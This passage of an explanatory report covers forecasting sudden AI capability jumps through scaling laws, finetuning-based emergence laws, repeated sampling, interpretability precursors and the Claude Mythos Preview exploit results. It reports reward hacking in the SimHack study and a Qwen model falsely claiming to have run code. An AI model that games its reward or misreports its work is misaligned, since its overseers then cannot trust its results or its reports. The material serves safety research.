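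The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. On the reading test CoQA, models trained on one web dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web text. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Trends also did not always hold across laboratories. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell with increasing scale in one project but rose steadily in another, which used a different architecture, prompts and number of answer options. This comparison covers only two projects, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

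*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) is more encouraging. It compares models of different sizes, trained with several strategies for stretching limited data, and finds that their average score on five benchmarks follows a single curve when plotted against loss. The five don't include GSM8K and HumanEval, where scores were close to random, so the researchers used the loss on the correct answers for those two instead. Averages also tend to be smoother than scores on single benchmarks, and a dangerous capability is usually a single ability.

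### Very small models

If loss is the reliable part, the next question is how small the small models can be. Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws don't work below about 100 million parameters. In the October 2026 study from Meta and New York University, Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning. Before each training run, a developer chooses hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The results depended heavily on how many combinations of settings they had tried at each size:

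| Combinations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | Visible, but imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need so many tries because good settings are rarer for them. Among the 4-million-parameter models, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character (a unit of loss) of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At the smaller size, four random combinations would all fall outside that range about 72% of the time, while 64 would almost never all do so. A forecaster who tries too few combinations fits the curve to scores that depend largely on luck.

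The search, with 256 runs at each of four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters, takes about a third as much compute as one run with 1 billion parameters. This is because compute grows with the square of model size if the data grows in proportion.

Tuning doesn't solve the problem of long extrapolations, though. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of runs. The laws' predictions agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because the laws implied very different values for E, the loss that no amount of scale can remove. Small models' losses are so far above E that they provide little information about it.

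A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose that x counts tenfold increases in compute, and compare these two laws:

loss = 2.0 + 2.0 × 0.5ˣ

loss = 1.8 + 2.19 × 0.555ˣ

For x = 0, 1 and 2, they differ by less than 0.03, which would be hard to notice in noisy data. At x = 6, or 10,000 times the compute of the largest small run, they differ by 0.17. On the steep part of the earlier S-curve, an error that large could change a score by more than 30 points.

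Lourie and colleagues had this problem when they compared two ways of arranging the layers of a language model. When they extrapolated to very large scale, one arrangement came out ahead if each could have its own E, but the other did if both shared the same E. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right, so they recommend comparing designs near the sizes that researchers have tested.

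### When the gains come from somewhere else

These methods work best when the large model is a bigger version of the small ones, which was roughly true of GPT-4. After pretraining, the long initial training on text, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to steer the model towards answers that people preferred. The model did about equally well on multiple-choice exams with and without this step, so a forecast based on pretraining alone would have captured most of its performance on them.

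Reinforcement learning now matters much more, and the run that OpenAI held back in August 2026 was a reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning doesn't aim to lower the loss on ordinary text, so we have no reason to expect a curve that converts pretraining loss into scores to stay the same afterwards. Lourie and colleagues warn that even changing the pretraining data breaks the link between loss and ability.

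Better methods can also produce a jump without any extra compute, which a forecast based only on compute would miss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) projects that a standard architecture would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as a modified one to match GPT-3's scores. Suppose that tenfold more compute lowers the task loss by 0.2. An improvement worth three times the compute would then lower it by about 0.1, enough to raise the score in the example above from 62.5% to about 82%.

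The developer can repeat the small runs with the new method, but the method may not help small and large models equally. Meta found this when it ended the training of some Llama 3 models with practice problems from two math benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24% on GSM8K and 6.4% on the harder benchmark, MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly changed, so the small model's results overstated the benefit for the large one. It would be worse for safety if a method did little for small models and a lot for large ones.

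Small training runs could easily underestimate how much reinforcement learning will improve a larger model. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and gets a reward only for a correct answer. A small model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will earn a reward on about 1.6% of the problems, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A larger model that succeeds once in ten attempts will earn one on 81% of them, so the same training might improve it a great deal even though it barely works on the small model.

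Forecasters can also predict the best score anyone could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, including the usual gains from later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to fit a curve near the top of the range of scores at each level of compute. It then checks curves fitted to earlier generations of models against the scores of later models. Such a curve is useful while training methods stay much the same, but it can't account for gains from a method nobody has used yet.

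Researchers outside the large companies also have little data for testing these forecasts. Of the five model families that van Adrichem and colleagues used, only Delphi was a true ladder, with models of different sizes trained on a single data recipe, and its models have had no reinforcement learning. The other four had gone through later training, but their developers had not designed them as controlled experiments. If a forecast fails on those families, it might be wrong about the effect of scale, or the developer might have made an unpublished change between one size and the next.

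## Finding a capability in models that still fail the test

When every available model scores zero, or no better than guessing, the scores have no trend to extrapolate. Researchers have instead tried training the models on the task to see how much training they need, or giving them so many attempts that even rare successes show up.

### Training on the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) define emergence prediction as the problem of predicting when better models will start to succeed at a task, using only models that do no better than chance on it. They measure this point by the models' loss instead of their size. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss tend to score about the same, so a forecaster can use many checkpoints from one training run instead of training many models.

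Their method finetunes an existing model, which means training it further on examples of one task. The usual alternative is few-shot prompting, where the model only sees a few solved examples in its prompt. With either approach, scores stay flat until the loss falls to a certain level and then climb. After finetuning, scores start to climb at a higher loss, which means in a weaker model. When the researchers used more examples, the climb started in even weaker models.

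They describe the flat line and the climb as:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the climb, and E is the loss at which it starts. The emergence law then says how E depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(ln D)^α + C

k, α and C are constants. Snell and colleagues fit both formulas together to the scores of many finetuned checkpoints. They then set D to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt, which is often about five. This gives the loss at which an ordinary model, without finetuning, should start to succeed.

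With made-up constants (k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.8), the law gives:

| Examples | Loss at which scores start to climb |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 1.81 |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.85 could observe the first three rows but would have to extrapolate the last. In this example, the forecast nearly equals C, which nobody can measure directly.

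Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version and checked the forecasts against the versions with 7 billion and 13 billion:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Longest lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
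| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

The last column comes from a separate test, which left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still succeed. The column compares the compute of the first model that had the ability with the compute of the best model used for the forecast.

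These errors are small, but the standard for success was loose. A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true point. In Meta's Llama 2 family, 0.1 nats separates the 13-billion-parameter model from the 34-billion one, so a forecast could be off by a factor of 2.6 in model size and still count as successful.

The 90% ranges that Snell and colleagues gave for their forecasts were also too narrow. The true value fell outside the range for two of the four benchmarks, and if the ranges were 90% reliable, two or more misses out of four would happen only about 5% of the time. On CoLA the ability appeared earlier than the whole range, which is the worse kind of error for a safety warning.

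The forecasts could also become much less accurate when the researchers used less data. They finetuned on two random samples of examples at each size. For CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.035 using only one of the samples but 1.557 using only the other, which made the second forecast useless. Leaving out just the last checkpoint raised the error on the same benchmark from 0.003 to 0.985.

On all four benchmarks, the ability was already known to appear in larger models, so the law's false-alarm rate is unknown. No one seems to have published a replication of the law on other models or tested it on a dangerous capability.

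Even the best lead, about four times the compute, wouldn't have covered the eightfold step from GPT-3 to PaLM. Snell and colleagues contrast it with the thousandfold lead of OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts, which started from small models that already had some successes.

### Two trial uses

Snell and colleagues also tried the law on two practical questions. The first was whether a developer could use it to tell which of two training datasets is better before training a large model. They tested this on the two versions of OpenLLaMA, which were trained on different data. The law correctly predicted that the second version would start to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, with both losses measured on the same web text. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and a random guess would have a 50% chance of getting it right.

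The other question was how large Llama 2 would have to be to begin solving APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The three sizes they tested solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them. The law predicted a starting point of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 billion to 500 billion. Another method of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 billion to 830 billion. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, so nobody can check the forecast. Meta's later model with 405 billion parameters was trained on different data, so it doesn't settle whether the forecast was right.

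### Teaching an ability or revealing one

When a finetuned model passes a test that it used to fail, it may have learned something new, or the training may have brought out an ability it already had. Snell and colleagues leave this open, and the emergence law could work either way, since it only needs a regular relationship between examples and scores. The difference matters for safety because, if finetuning reveals an existing ability, the current model is already dangerous in the hands of anyone who can finetune it, and a forecast about the next model comes too late. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note many cases where people have drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

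There is good evidence that finetuning often reveals capabilities a model already has. Snell and colleagues found that a very restricted form of finetuning shifted the point at which models start to improve on MMLU about as far as training every parameter did. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full finetuning. It's hard to see how so few parameters could hold a new skill.

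*Bits That Count* measures the same thing by estimating how many bits of generally useful information a model absorbs from the examples. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops the theory behind this measure.

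There is also more evidence that the jump on MMLU partly reflects learning the exam format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, finetuned older models from many families on questions from *other* multiple-choice benchmarks. The compute at which MMLU scores began to rise fell steadily:

| Finetuning examples | Pretraining compute at which scores start to rise (operations) |
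|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

This independently supports the shift that Snell and colleagues found, although it doesn't test their forecasts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU for the same compute. The gap all but disappeared once every model had the same finetuning. It also disappeared when they stopped listing the options and scored each answer by the probability the model gave it. Apparently the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but had no more knowledge than the older ones.

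If a developer adds exam-style questions to the next model's pretraining data, the ability will appear earlier than the emergence law predicts from the old data.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a practical way to tell the two cases apart. They finetune a model on examples of a behavior while updating only a small share of the trainable parameters, then compare the result with full finetuning. One of their tests used a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Another team had needed a large search to find prompts that trigger this. Finetuning 5% of the parameters produced the false claims at 64% of the level reached by full finetuning. For two behaviors that the search had not found, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

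When Kane and colleagues trained all the parameters, the difference disappeared, because the model could then learn any of the three. Snell and colleagues got their main results by training all the parameters, so those results can't show whether the small models already had the abilities. But Kane and colleagues studied behaviors that any of these models could produce, and the difference might be less clear for a skill such as writing exploits.

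### Counting rare successes

Repeated sampling avoids the question of teaching, because it leaves the model unchanged. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds on average once in 10,000 tries, a test with 100 tries has about a 1% chance of recording a success, while a test with 30,000 tries has about a 95% chance.

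In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this into a test called PassUntil. The model keeps answering a question until it has been right r times, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, its score is r/K. They stop at 100,000 attempts if the model is still failing.

The score is rough. With r = 1, a model whose true success rate is 1 in 1,000 will average about 7 in 1,000, because a lucky early success gives a very high score. This matters more for reading the scores as real success rates than for comparing models. A model can also succeed by guessing. For one task, naming a film from a string of emoji, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could easily guess them.

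They trained two series of models on different data and used the sizes from 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They did this in two ways, by fitting one curve to the average score and by fitting a separate curve to each question:

| Task | Actual score | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.99% | 9% | 0.05% |
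| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 21% | 3% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.35% | 9% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.26% | 9% | 19% |

Hu and colleagues give the 0.05% figure in their abstract. It is the best of eight, and a match that close must be partly luck. The others are still impressive for scores that an ordinary test would often record as zero. But the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the forecast. Because training data grew in proportion to size, that is about 2.6 times the compute, a shorter lead than Snell and colleagues managed on MMLU. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also notes that the results may not carry over to larger models, where researchers have reported most jumps.

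PassUntil works poorly on multiple-choice tests, because a model that keeps guessing will soon be right. Hu and colleagues based their forecasts on the same kind of formula OpenAI used for GPT-4, with model size in place of compute, but some tasks did not follow it. They tried eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, and on five of them performance improved faster and faster compared with the formula. A forecast from the small models would therefore have been too low, and the error would have grown with model size.

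Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two mechanisms fit better, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two, so it would probably have fit better even if the idea were wrong. They call their check of the idea superficial.

### When no attempt succeeds

On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. This is much more likely to happen on long tasks. Suppose that breaking into a network takes ten steps and that a model has a 20% chance of completing each one. The whole attack would work about once in 10 million attempts, so PassUntil would stop after 100,000 attempts with a score of zero about 99% of the time. If the next model has a 60% chance at each step, it will break in about once in 165 attempts.

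Testers could instead start the model partway through the task and measure each step separately, which takes only a few dozen attempts per step. But they would have to know the steps in advance, and a better model might complete the task using different steps.

Researchers also need a way to check all those answers. A program can test whether code works, and often whether a software exploit does. But an expert has to judge whether advice on making a biological weapon would really help, and that work is too slow to repeat 100,000 times.

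Snell and colleagues found that the smallest sets of finetuning examples, often a few hundred, were the most informative. For a dangerous task, even a few hundred worked examples could be expensive to write and risky to keep. The researchers also warn that finetuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills.

### Rare behavior in a single model

Sampling can also help forecast what an existing model will do once many people use it. A developer may test a few thousand requests before release, while users send billions.

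A model's average success rate on single attempts is a poor guide to its success over many attempts. If a model has a 1% chance on every problem, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63% of them. If it always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the rest, the average is the same but extra attempts add nothing. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate how difficulty varies across problems and use most of their attempts on the hardest ones. Their method forecasts success over many attempts more accurately than earlier methods did, but it assumes that attempts are independent, which excludes an attacker who learns from each failure.

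Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work mostly from Anthropic, looked at many different requests instead of many attempts at one. For each request they estimated p, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. They then looked at how p grows for the worst request as the number of requests, n, increases:

−ln p = c × n^(−d)

c and d are constants, fitted to the ten worst requests in the test. Suppose that the worst of 100 requests has a 0.001% chance of a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The formula then gives 1.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 8.3% for the worst of 100,000.

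They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Claude. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the rest must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even an error by a large factor could be a small difference in absolute risk.

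Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to write one specific harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for the keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

This kind of warning is useful, but it only covers how one model will behave as it receives more requests, not how a larger model will behave. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests, which is doubtful when people are actively looking for a way around the safeguards.

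Further training can also make a rare behavior common. Reinforcement learning can encourage reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models to solve programming problems in an environment with a known loophole, and recorded when each model began cheating on at least half of its attempts. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point, so the initial rate of cheating doesn't always predict which model will get there first. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and chance all affected the timing.

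Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks how likely a model is to cheat on each problem and how each round of rewards changes that likelihood. They fitted it to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. For eight new training setups, its forecast of the typical point at which cheating took over was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating the same point from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%, because the runs varied so much. But the runs used to fit the simulator already included cheating on the same set of problems, so it can't predict a loophole that no model has found yet.

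## Precursors inside a single training run

Sometimes a change inside a model comes before a change in what it can do. The best-understood case involves the simple skill of continuing a pattern that has already appeared in the text, which language models learn early in training and rather suddenly.

### Induction heads

Language models process text partly with components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information mainly from those with the most weight. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once in a text and the model has just read "Mrs" again. The induction head puts most of its weight on the token that followed the earlier "Mrs", which raises the probability of "Dursley".

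An induction head can't by itself find a token that followed "Mrs", because nothing in the token "Dursley" shows that "Mrs" came before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer provides this by copying some information about each token into the next one. A model with only one layer has no earlier layer, so it can't normally form an induction head.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which was only 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models. At the same point, the models became much better at using earlier text in the context window, and their loss curves show a small bump.

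In small models, removing the induction heads eliminated much of this improvement. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two changes happened together, and the timing is rough because each model had only about 15 checkpoints. Induction heads may also be only a stage in developing the ability to learn from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that many function-vector heads, which help a model work out what task its examples show, start as induction heads and then change during training.

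The previous-token head is a more promising precursor than radon or foreshocks because it is part of the mechanism. But Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, can also build induction heads in a different way, using the positions of tokens. Monitoring only for previous-token heads could miss those heads.

### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had also found hidden progress before a jump, in a much simpler setting. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained tiny models to add numbers that wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The models saw 30% of the possible sums and soon memorized them, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

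Nanda and colleagues worked out how one model did the addition. It turned each number into an angle, added the angles, and gave each possible answer c a score made up of terms like this:

cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and the term is largest when c is the right answer. The model used five values of w, called its key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues then measured the loss at earlier points in training, once with only the key frequencies and once without them. Both losses had changed steadily before the jump. The model first memorized the sums, then gradually built the general method, and finally lost the memorized answers because training also shrank unneeded parameters. Accuracy jumped only in the last stage.

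These measures would have been hard to use as a warning because Nanda and colleagues learned the key frequencies from the finished model. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

### Timing from the training settings

Induction heads are easier to forecast because researchers already know what to look for. Their timing also depends heavily on two settings that a developer chooses before training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula:

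number of updates = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

If a model reads 16 passages per update (B = 16), each 1,024 tokens long (C = 1,024), induction heads should start to form after about 2,800 updates, where an update is one adjustment of the parameters. Model size made no significant difference to this timing between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, so a small model can show when a large one with the same settings will learn this skill.

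The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed timing, but over such a wide range of settings the errors can still be sizable. For Pythia, a family of open models with many public checkpoints, the formula predicts that the skill begins to appear at about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found no sign of the skill in five Pythia models at 1.07 billion tokens and a sharp jump by the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since Aoyama and colleagues marked the first upturn and Howe marked the jump.

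The formula also gives the same answer for every seed. Howe tried to forecast the differences that remain.

### Forecasting each run

Howe trained 30 two-layer models, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language in which each token's probabilities depended on the token before it and some passages repeated. The event occurred when a model predicted random sequences at least 2 nats better the second time they appeared (roughly a sevenfold rise in the probability of the right token) in two consecutive tests. The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10, meaning it put roughly a tenth of its weight on the previous token.

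The models learned the skill after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The alarms came in almost the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. They came a median of 975 steps before the event, about 15% of the time to the event.

An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well. Yet even with the best loss threshold, which Howe chose with hindsight, its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the event. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't show that an alarm is useful, because an alarm that goes off during every event also puts the events in the right order. Early improvement in copying was almost uncorrelated with timing (−0.03).

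Howe used the first 15 runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the event fell within it in all 15 of the other runs. Without the alarm, a guess of 6,525 steps for every run, based only on typical timing, would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The alarm cut the largest error to about 150 steps, though the range of event timings was narrow to begin with.

### Blocked runs and blind tests

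Howe also trained models that could not learn the skill, to test for false alarms. Ten learned from text without repeated passages, where induction heads would not help, and five had only one layer. These blocked runs provide cases without an event, which the lists of anomalies before the Tangshan earthquake lacked.

For the blind tests, Howe published the rule before training the new models, much as seismologists lodge their forecasts in advance:

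| Test | What changed | Events inside the interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in the blocked runs without repetition and cause false alarms. The heads didn't form, because the current token in that language is enough to predict the next one and the previous token adds little.

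That suggested a way to trigger false alarms. Howe built a language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one, so that previous-token heads were useful even without repetition. This one change to the training text raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 100% (10 out of 10 blocked runs).

A combined alarm fixed this by requiring both a previous-token head and some early improvement in copying at the same test. Howe had specified it before the experiment, and it gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that learned the skill, the alarm always came before the skill, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. However, the shortest lead was 1,525 steps, so the original interval would have been too early for all ten.

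The combined alarm gave no false alarms in any of the 33 blocked runs. If those runs were a random sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. But the runs came from only a few designs, and the simple alarm also had a perfect record until Howe tried a new design.

### The failed predictions

The fixed interval broke down when Howe changed the speed of learning. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of passages per update made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came, at the median, 84% of the way to the event. This suggests a proportional rule:

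time of event ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Howe then forecast events at a new learning rate, using an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. All five events fell inside it, but that interval is much wider. For an alarm at 5,500 steps, it runs from about 6,100 to 7,500, which covers most of the range in the original 30 runs. The proportional rule works under more conditions but loses most of the precision that made the first result impressive. Five successes out of five would also not be surprising if the interval contained the event only 60% of the time.

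Before the experiments, Howe wrote down which results would count as failures, and later listed those that occurred. Many came from 466 earlier runs on grokking. In one set of arithmetic tasks, no alarm could keep its false-alarm rate below 5%, because blocked runs showed stronger signs of progress than runs that were about to succeed. Thresholds fitted on one type of task did not work on another. One signal's apparent 34,200 steps of warning were mostly a response to Howe's own changes to the training.

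Howe tuned one alarm to avoid false positives. Under ordinary training, it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps. That warning time fell sharply when Howe changed the training method, because the measurements used to suppress false alarms no longer meant the same thing. AI companies often change their methods between models, so this is the most worrying failure for a developer.

Howe reports failures openly, which makes the successes more credible. Still, one researcher did this work and registered the forecasts in a public code repository rather than with an outside body.

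### The luck of the seed

In all of Howe's runs, the model learned the skill at about the same time. For other skills, the random seed can determine whether a model learns them at all.

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped. On a counting task with the same data and settings, scores jumped suddenly as model size increased with one random seed and rose steadily with another.

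They also found two clusters in a language model. They reset the last layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter model 80 times and retrained it each time on text that was 10% MMLU exam questions. Some copies stayed near 0% because they never learned to give a valid answer, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. Resetting one layer takes less compute than training a model from scratch but only approximates it, so this is weaker evidence than the addition results.

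In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined complete training runs for ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to finish a repeated list of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between seeds. The probability of the right answer also jumped, so the scoring rule didn't cause the sudden improvement.

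They then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and put them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing ability, which suggests that the earlier checkpoint failed mainly because it didn't attend to the right tokens. The method can't give advance warning as it stands, because they used the later checkpoint to choose the heads. They also defined each task by a single example, and the model could become able to solve other examples of the same task at different times.

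Average scores hide much of this randomness. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared the same 50 runs on standard benchmarks and found only two clear outliers. But on individual questions, agreement between models that differed only in their seeds was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

### What one small run can tell a forecaster

Forecasts that extrapolate from small models to large ones often use a single training run at each size. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of learning a skill at one size and a 60% chance at the next. The smaller model will fail and the larger one succeed 36% of the time, which looks like a jump. The reverse will happen 16% of the time, and the skill will seem to disappear with scale.

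More small runs would make rare successes easier to detect. If 5% of small models learn a skill, a single run has only a 5% chance of success, but 59 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, rare successes appeared at sizes well below the one where most runs succeeded, so they could be an early warning that a larger model will probably learn the skill.

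The developer will still usually train only one large model, so the best possible forecast may be a probability. Larger models learned more reliably in these studies, but the skills were easy for them. For an ability that the largest model can barely learn, the random seed might matter as much as it did for the small models.

An alarm like Howe's has an advantage here because it uses signals from the run itself and doesn't depend on another seed behaving the same way.

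### The distance to large models

Howe's models were small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. Larger public models give some support, since the previous-token head also came first in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo. In OLMo 2, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens, when the copying skill was still absent. The skill had appeared by the next checkpoint Howe used, at 21 billion, so the lead could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 billion tokens. These families also provide too few runs and early checkpoints to test forecasts for individual seeds.

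Copying a pattern is also a single, well-defined skill, and researchers had already mapped the circuit behind it. Nobody has done the same for breaking into computer systems, which probably combines many skills. Researchers might have to study a model that already has this ability before they know what to look for in the next one, and the next model might do it differently.

Blocked runs would also be hard to make. Howe could remove every repeated passage from an artificial language. To block software exploitation, a developer would have to remove the training data that teaches it, which might include much of the data that teaches ordinary programming. An AI company could do this with small models but would be very unlikely to train a second frontier model just to test for false alarms.

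The lead time might also be short. In a 100-day training run, induction heads would form in the first day or two, so an alarm that went off 84% of the way to that point would give four to eight hours' notice. If the same proportion held for an ability that appeared on day 60, the alarm would give nine to ten days' notice, but Howe can't yet explain the proportion and has measured it for only one skill.

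## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in software exploitation

In the spring of 2026, AI models became much better at exploiting security flaws in software, which means turning them into working attacks. This is one of the few dangerous capability jumps with published measurements from both before and after. On March 6, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On April 7, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at both that Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

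### From two exploits to 181

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier result, in which Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them severe. The team then asked it to write exploits for the flaws it had reported. Two of several hundred attempts succeeded, and the attempts cost about $4,000 in total.

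In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the new model and got 181 working exploits and 29 partial successes. Anthropic had by then turned the experiment into a fixed test of 250 attempts, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. If the 181 successes came from those attempts, the success rate was 72%.

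The test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of Firefox's defenses. Nearly all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In all, it could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

Other tests also show a jump, but its size varies a lot:

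| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitBench: full control of the program | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits | 15 of 898 flaws | 157 of 898 |
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 67% | 83% |

The ExploitBench and ExploitGym results come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, but only 1.2 times as often on CyberGym, which doesn't require a working exploit and was already fairly easy for Opus 4.6.

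### What was visible beforehand

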